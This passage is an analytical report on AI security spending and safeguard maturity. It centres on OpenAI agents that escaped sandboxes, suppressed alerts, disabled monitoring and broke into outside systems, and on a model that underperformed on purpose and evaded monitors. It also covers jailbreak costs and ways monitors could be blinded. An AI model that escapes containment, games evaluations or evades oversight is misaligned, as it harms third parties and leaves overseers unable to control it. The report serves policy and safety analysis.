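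It also leaves out the cost of pausing training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If holding back that model cost OpenAI even 1% of a year's revenue at the lower rate, the loss would be $400 million, more than twice the yearly cost of the search. The loss may be smaller because OpenAI had other products to sell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI later launched a mid-range model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of the cost of its flagship.

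Other organisations pay for part of the damage. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed several Australian government websites without authorisation, including a service that publishes Medicare statistics. One agent had been asked to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and notified the first four agencies between 10 and 24 September. It sent a sixth notice on 2 October, after discovering that agents had reached unpublished historical data on bushfires. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Australian government has told its agencies to review their older technology. OpenAI has offered Australia a taskforce and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, which probably cost it less than cash would.

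The number of known cases was still in dispute in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and one incident can affect several organisations or none, so the number can't be compared directly with the 100 notices. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI calls its effort "extensive and transparent".

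### Did other developers respond?

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement within days by searching its own past tests, and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. That discovery led to the pause in its higher-risk training and to the new classifier for escape attempts.

But the break-in explains only part of Anthropic's spending. The company had started moving engineers to security in April, three months earlier, and no incident prompted the later delay to its next base model.

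Rivals can also push each other to be more cautious. In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed its first agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

There is little evidence that the incident made other developers spend more. Google DeepMind and Meta updated their safety frameworks in April, too early for the incident to have been the reason. An OpenAI spokesperson says that every major AI company has identified the problem of misaligned agents, but a company can identify a problem without spending much on it. The developers don't publish security budgets that would let readers compare spending before and after July. Some of the response may also have cost little, because competitors learned from OpenAI's account which tests to check.

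### What customers can demand

OpenAI's customers had little direct reason to react, because the agents came from the company's research systems and OpenAI says the break-in did not affect customer data or how its products worked. Judging by the revenue reports, a mass departure is unlikely. But the reports come from different sources, and OpenAI released Astra between them, so they can't show whether some cautious customers left.

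Business buyers commonly ask a software supplier for an outside auditor's report on its security controls, prompt notice of data breaches, and limits on how it may use their data. The auditor's report usually covers the systems that hold customers' data. It may well leave out a research cluster used to train unreleased models, the kind of system where the July break-in began.

Contracts also commonly cap what a supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for an AI agent and the agent causes $5 million of damage, the supplier would owe at most $200,000 under such a cap, or 4% of the loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap. Hugging Face and the Australian agencies, however, could not have recovered their costs through any customer's contract.

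### Why insurers are cautious

Insurers can reward companies for adopting safeguards if they can measure the safeguards' effect. If a safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 4% to 1%, the insurer's expected yearly payout falls from $4 million to $1 million. The insurer can then cut the premium by up to $3 million a year, and the company saves money if the safeguard costs less than the cut.

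Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Munich Re and a few specialist firms sell separate cover for failures of AI systems, mostly to businesses that build or use AI products.

One reason for insurers to be cautious is that a single flaw in a popular model can harm many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The average payout is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would make them all claim at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average payout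 is still $100 million a year, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

An insurance exclusion gives a company a reason to spend on safeguards only if someone can make the company pay for the harm its insurer won't cover.

### What the laws require

Three laws show the range of duties and penalties for developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Main security duties | In force | Highest penalty |
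|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers theft of weights, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
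| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois will add annual audits from 2028.

For a company with yearly revenue of $40 billion, the highest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, enough to pay for OpenAI's search of its records for more than six years. The limit is based on the previous financial year's revenue, so it is lower relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company. California's highest penalty for one violation would pay for two days of the search. A company that considered only the fine would have little reason to delay a model by six weeks to comply with California's law, but it might do so to comply with the EU's.

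The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The code names insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Security against those attackers is close to RAND's SL3 and well short of protection against the most capable states.

These laws may also not cover incidents like the one in July. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. California's law covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, and the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. The law also counts it as a critical incident when a model deceives its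 developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it is debatable whether the July agents meet that test.

### The voluntary accord

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of their safety controls. It carries no legal penalty, yet OpenAI cited it seven weeks later when it announced its four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what they will do:

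- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

The evaluators get access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, which goes well beyond the published framework that California requires. According to ITPro, political pressure forced OpenAI to sign the agreement. California sued OpenAI the same day, but the lawsuit itself is unlikely to be the cause because agreements this detailed take longer than a day to negotiate.

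OpenAI still chooses its evaluators and negotiates their terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

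Such terms matter because they can limit what reviewers examine. Fortune reported that OpenAI limited the earlier outside review of the Hugging Face break-in to roughly the week of the attack, and that the reviewers did not examine a separate break-in at OpenAI itself.

### The case for liability

Liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause to others, which is the harm they have least reason to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm to outsiders. If a company expects to pay for more than 30% of that harm, building the safeguard is cheaper. The company, rather than the government, can decide which sandbox or monitor to use.

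California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of whether laws make companies spend more on security. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November under two broad state laws, against unfair business practices and public nuisances. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while assuring the public that its testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for an industry-wide problem. No court has ruled on the claims.

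The possible penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, which is less than the cost of ten hours of OpenAI's search, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users as separate violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Court-ordered changes that slowed OpenAI's training could easily cost more than the fines.

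Liability gives companies the most reason to spend on security when victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. Tracing harm can be hard. The Australian agencies learned of the June intrusions because OpenAI told them, and someone who builds a weapon with help from several AI models may leave no evidence of which one mattered. A company worth $5 billion also can't pay for a $100 billion catastrophe, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other $95 billion of harm.

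Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. In his complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that agents had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to search 50 petabytes of records for evidence that could be used against the company. Penalties that are lower for incidents a company finds and reports promptly would reduce this problem, especially if the penalties for hiding incidents were much higher.

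### When compliance replaces security

A company can meet a legal duty without becoming much safer. If a law requires a published framework, the company can hire people to write and update it while its engineers carry on as before. Auditors may also prefer questions with clear answers, such as whether the company keeps logs, to harder ones, such as whether anyone would notice an attack in those logs. Security staff who have to collect documents for several regulators also have less time for repairs.

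OpenAI's sandbox shows what a checklist can miss. The company had tested and approved it before the July break-in, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on the evaluation. An audit in June could have confirmed that OpenAI had a tested sandbox and a working monitor and still have missed the danger. To find it, the auditors would have had to go through a list of every place where agents were running and check which ones had no monitor.

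## How long do safeguards take to mature?

Classifiers that screen chats for help with biological or chemical weapons could mature within one to two years. Agent monitoring will probably take two to four years, and agent sandboxes three to five. These ranges are the author's own estimates, because specialists' published forecasts with dates mostly concern theft of model weights. In that area, the SL5 task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

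### Four tests of maturity

A mature safeguard passes four tests:

1. It works against determined attackers. Skilled people can spend weeks on it without finding a reliable way through. For monitors and sandboxes, the attacker may be the agent itself.
2. Its cost is tolerable. It adds a few per cent to the computing, and ordinary users seldom notice it.
3. It covers all relevant traffic, including the company's own training runs and evaluations.
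4. Outsiders can check all this, and can check it again when the model or the safeguard changes.

A company can easily meet one requirement for a safeguard by failing another. A classifier that refuses nearly every biology question is hard to bypass but useless to biologists. Monitoring only the riskiest agents uses less computing power, but it left OpenAI's evaluations unmonitored in July 2026.

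The table gives the position in late 2026.

| | Determined attackers | Cost | Coverage | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat classifiers | The best hold up for hours or longer | Low in computing, higher in blocked work | Good at a few companies, mainly for weapons and cyberattacks | Regular, but often rushed |
| Agent monitoring | Unproven, since Astra can sometimes evade it when told to | About 20% extra computing | Nearly complete at OpenAI, unclear elsewhere | Just beginning |
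| Agent sandboxes | Strong models still find ways out | High when a company adds them late | Incomplete | Few, and some repairs remain unverified |

### How much effort it takes to beat a chat safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they had found one for every system they tested.

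An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that gave access to one model's answers about biological misuse. The same job took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak with a model released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The 40-fold increase over six months was between two models chosen from a wide range, and safeguards as a whole didn't improve that much. AISI found that basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. The same model could also be well defended against questions about biology and poorly defended in other areas. Safeguards on open-weight models were among the easiest to defeat.

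More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. If that is right, a company can't count on its next model being harder to attack just because it is more capable, but a company that is behind can catch up by putting more effort into its defences.

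Safeguards against cyberattacks are a more recent case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, which may have fixed the weakness, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

A comparison from July 2026 puts prices on the differences. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, ran the same automated attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

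- For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.
- FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The strongest models were therefore at least 240 times as expensive to attack as the weakest. But $14,000 is not much for a criminal group, and the figure is based on an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. Its toolkit recombines known techniques, whereas AISI's experts also invent new ones, so FAR.AI's failure to find a jailbreak is only weak evidence that none exists.

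The gap between models matters because someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok. Anthropic's classifiers still help while its models are more capable than others, but that lead doesn't last. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a safeguard takes a year to mature after a dangerous ability first appears, people may already be able to get that ability from a model without safeguards.

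AISI calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair software or prepare for new kinds of attack. By this standard, a chat safeguard can be worthwhile long before it is mature, provided it is in place on the day the model comes out.

### Why agents are harder

Methods for protecting agents are at an earlier stage. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no type of defence that did well on scalability, robustness, overhead and coverage together. Stronger protection consistently took more time and computing. Most of the defences dealt with instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Researchers had done much less testing of attacks through messages between agents. OpenAI's agents used such messages to coordinate before they broke into Hugging Face.

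Monitoring is strongest on coverage, at least at OpenAI. It is much less certain to catch a model that is trying to hide. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected when testers told it to. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

OpenAI thinks the problem is limited for now because Astra evaded the monitors mainly when testers instructed it to, and because OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. A model that can't reason in secret should struggle to hide a plan that needs a lot of reasoning. Both findings are about the current model, and OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously.

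For sandboxes, even the tools for measuring progress are new. In March 2026, AISI published what it describes as the first benchmark for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the human operators. Later in the year, agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. AISI changed its security afterwards and wrote on 1 October that work remained. Testing dangerous models is AISI's main job, so a typical company that runs agents is unlikely to do better.

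Some researchers doubt that sandboxes can ever mature enough to be sufficient on their own. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because she expects agents to be much more capable in six months (Sabin, 2026, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). She thinks developers also have to train models that don't want to cheat.

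Her argument is strongest against a sandbox that has to contain an agent on its own. With a good monitor outside, the sandbox only needs to delay the agent until people notice and stop it. In OpenAI's replay of the July break-in, the monitors raised the alarm with more than a day to spare. But this setup fails if the agent can also deceive the monitor, and a more capable agent may be better at both escaping the sandbox and deceiving the monitor.

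### What ended the delay for web encryption and chip cards

Two older security technologies worked for many years before they were widely used. In each case, the delay ended when somebody changed who paid.

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, but two decades later most pages still loaded without it. A site needed a certificate to prove its identity. Certificates usually cost money every year, and someone had to install and renew them by hand. In December 2015, a nonprofit service called Let's Encrypt opened to the public with free certificates that software could install and renew. Google then put pressure on sites to switch by having its Chrome browser label unencrypted login and payment pages "not secure" from January 2017, and all unencrypted pages from July 2018.

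According to Mozilla, about 40% of page loads in its Firefox browser used HTTPS at the end of 2015, about half in early 2017 and about 80% in early 2020.

Chip cards are harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. Much of Europe used them by the mid-2000s, but American shops had little reason to buy new terminals, since the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a copy of it in a shop. In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from October 2015 the loss would fall on whichever of the two, bank or shop, had not adopted the chip.

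If criminals use copied cards to take $1,000 of goods a year from a shop, and a new $500 terminal would prevent this, the shop saves nothing by buying the terminal as long as the bank covers the loss. Once the shop has to cover the loss, the terminal pays for itself in six months.

Visa counted about 392,000 American shops that accepted chip cards in September 2015. By the end of 2018 it counted more than three million, roughly two-thirds of all American shops. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with the new terminals had fallen by about three-quarters. Petrol stations, where replacing the equipment cost more, got an extension until April 2021.

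Both technologies therefore took three to five years to become normal even after the obstacle was gone. AI companies could move faster because a few developers run most of the leading models, whereas millions of shops and websites had to act separately.

AI has close equivalents to some of these changes. Anthropic has published a method for building cheaper classifiers, which resembles the free certificates, although competitors still have to adapt it to their own models. FAR.AI's public ranking could work a little like the browser warning. FAR.AI has also published a minimum standard, based only on defences that some developers already use, and suggests governments could require it when they buy AI. So far, AI has no rule like the one for chip cards that would make the developer with the weaker safeguard pay for the harm.

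### Where the comparison fails

Any browser can check in a fraction of a second whether a website has a valid certificate. Encryption also protects every message regardless of the sender's intent. A chat classifier has to infer that intent, and testers may need days to find out how well it does.

The bigger difference is how quickly attackers' capabilities improve. Criminals were not much better at copying chips in 2018 than in 2015. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months, and it has since reported a faster pace. Even at the eight-month rate, those tasks would become 64 times as long in the roughly four years that HTTPS use took to grow from 40% to 80%.

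This changes what maturity means, because a finished safeguard may not stay good enough. If a safeguard holds for *L* months before new models defeat it, and the company takes *B* months to build a better one but begins only after the failure, then:

share of time protected = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If *L* is six months, as Cotra has it, and *B* is the ten months OpenAI took to extend its monitoring, a company is protected 38% of the time. Cutting *B* to two months raises the share to 75%. The company can close the gap entirely by starting each replacement *B* months before needing it, but then it has to guess what its future models will be able to do.

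The chip-card rule would also be harder to apply to AI than it looks. A bank can usually tell that a copied card caused a loss and which shop accepted it, but harm from AI models is much harder to trace. After chips made cards harder to copy, much of the fraud moved to online purchases, where the chip doesn't help. Attackers who give up on a well-defended AI model can likewise move to another one.

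### What could make the work faster

OpenAI expects models soon to drive most security work, including defence against other models. It considers this crucial because safeguards would then improve along with the models they guard. OpenAI gives no date, but the shift has already begun. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 chips running for a year, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it planned to continue after release. At an assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, that computing time would cost about $1 million, a small sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue.

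The results also seem to be improving. OpenAI reports that in its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. A company's own tests can make its model look safer than it is, particularly if the model's training covered similar attacks, so the improvement against a new attack may be smaller.

Defenders are also using models on ordinary infrastructure. In July, AISI used them to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. A mistake of this kind let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September.

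Attackers can automate their work too. In February, AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders have an advantage because they can run such a tool before release and fix what it finds, but, as Anderson describes, an attacker still needs only one weakness.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows a different limit. Three researchers had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning. Even reading ten hours a day each, they would have had about nine seconds for each message or file and no time for anything else. They relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the break-in. They don't believe it misled them, but Sabin reports that they can't confirm this. As models take over more security work, people will more often have to trust one model's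 account of another.

Developers may save the most time by copying existing defences. FAR.AI says the most robust safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, and that every weakness it found belongs to a known type for which defences already exist. A developer that starts now can therefore skip much of the research. However, developers don't automatically adopt methods that are public. Google DeepMind had built its own probe-based system against cyberattacks by January, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did badly in the July tests, which don't show whether Google was using that system on this model.

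### What could make it slower

New abilities can reopen a problem that seemed solved. A classifier tuned to chat may fail when the same model starts using tools, and a sandbox that contained one generation of models may not contain the next. AISI found in simulations that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. But in OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse in a cyber test. A company that had tested only everyday coding would have missed the problem.

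Monitoring could even get worse. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review. It concludes that current methods largely work on today's models, but that the conditions these methods depend on are likely to erode and newer methods are not yet ready to replace them. The report lists more than 20 ways this could happen.

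The most serious setback to monitoring may come if developers switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers, which would leave monitors no written reasoning to read. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or undoing the suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, losing the written reasoning would weaken monitoring but not ruin it. AISI adds that companies don't routinely track many of the properties that monitoring depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

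Outside testing is also under strain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several groups may share a single connection and soon reach its usage limit. Larger tests need more computing power, and good test material is expensive. One evaluation company wanted to build a test around unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

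The shortage of testing time gets worse as safeguards improve. If a jailbreak that once took an expert seven hours to find took 40 times as long, a single tester would need 280 hours, or seven working weeks. A tester with three days would report finding no jailbreak, whether the safeguard was good or excellent.

Testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short deadlines and limited access to this. OpenAI's November agreements with its four evaluators are more generous. They also allow some testing during training, which addresses Apollo Research head Marius Hobbhahn's point that a misaligned model can do harm before its release.

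Giving outside evaluators wider access also creates a security risk. A report from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, finds that the access companies give them is poorly secured. State-backed hackers could exploit that access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A company that gives a small testing group full access to a new model may have to protect that group's computers nearly as well as its own, which takes more money and time.

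### Estimates for each safeguard

The dates below are the author's estimates of when each safeguard will pass all four tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each range has perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the true date. The estimates exclude models with published weights, because their users can switch off most of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Author's own estimate | Main remaining obstacle |
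|---|---|---|
| Chat classifiers for biological and chemical weapons | End of 2027 to end of 2028 | Blocked research, and uneven protection across models |
| Chat classifiers for cyberattacks | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | Attack and defence look alike |
| Agent monitoring | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | Models that can hide their reasoning |
| Agent sandboxes | End of 2029 to end of 2031 | Agents that find new software flaws |

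The first estimate is the most reliable because two companies have already built strong classifiers, the computing costs little, and other companies can copy them. Most of the remaining time would be spent making sure biologists can work normally and letting outsiders test the classifiers sufficiently. A purchasing rule based on something like FAR.AI's minimum standard could bring the date forward to mid-2027.

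Cyber classifiers take longer to mature because companies can't easily decide what the classifiers should block. Trusted access programmes help, but they have to reach far more defenders before the strict default stops hindering their work.

The computing cost of monitoring will probably fall first. Anthropic needed about a year to make its chat screening cheap, and even if doing the same for agent monitoring takes twice as long, OpenAI could have a system that uses much less computing by late 2028. It is harder to predict when monitoring will become robust, but 2030 is too early to expect it if the leading developers move to models that don't reason in text.

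The estimate for sandboxes is little more than a guess. It assumes that companies will finish moving old workloads to isolated systems by 2028 and that AI tools will have found most of the easy flaws in common software by then. It also assumes that a monitor watches every sandbox. Without monitors, Cotra's objection holds, and companies would have to test and rebuild their sandboxes for each new generation of models.
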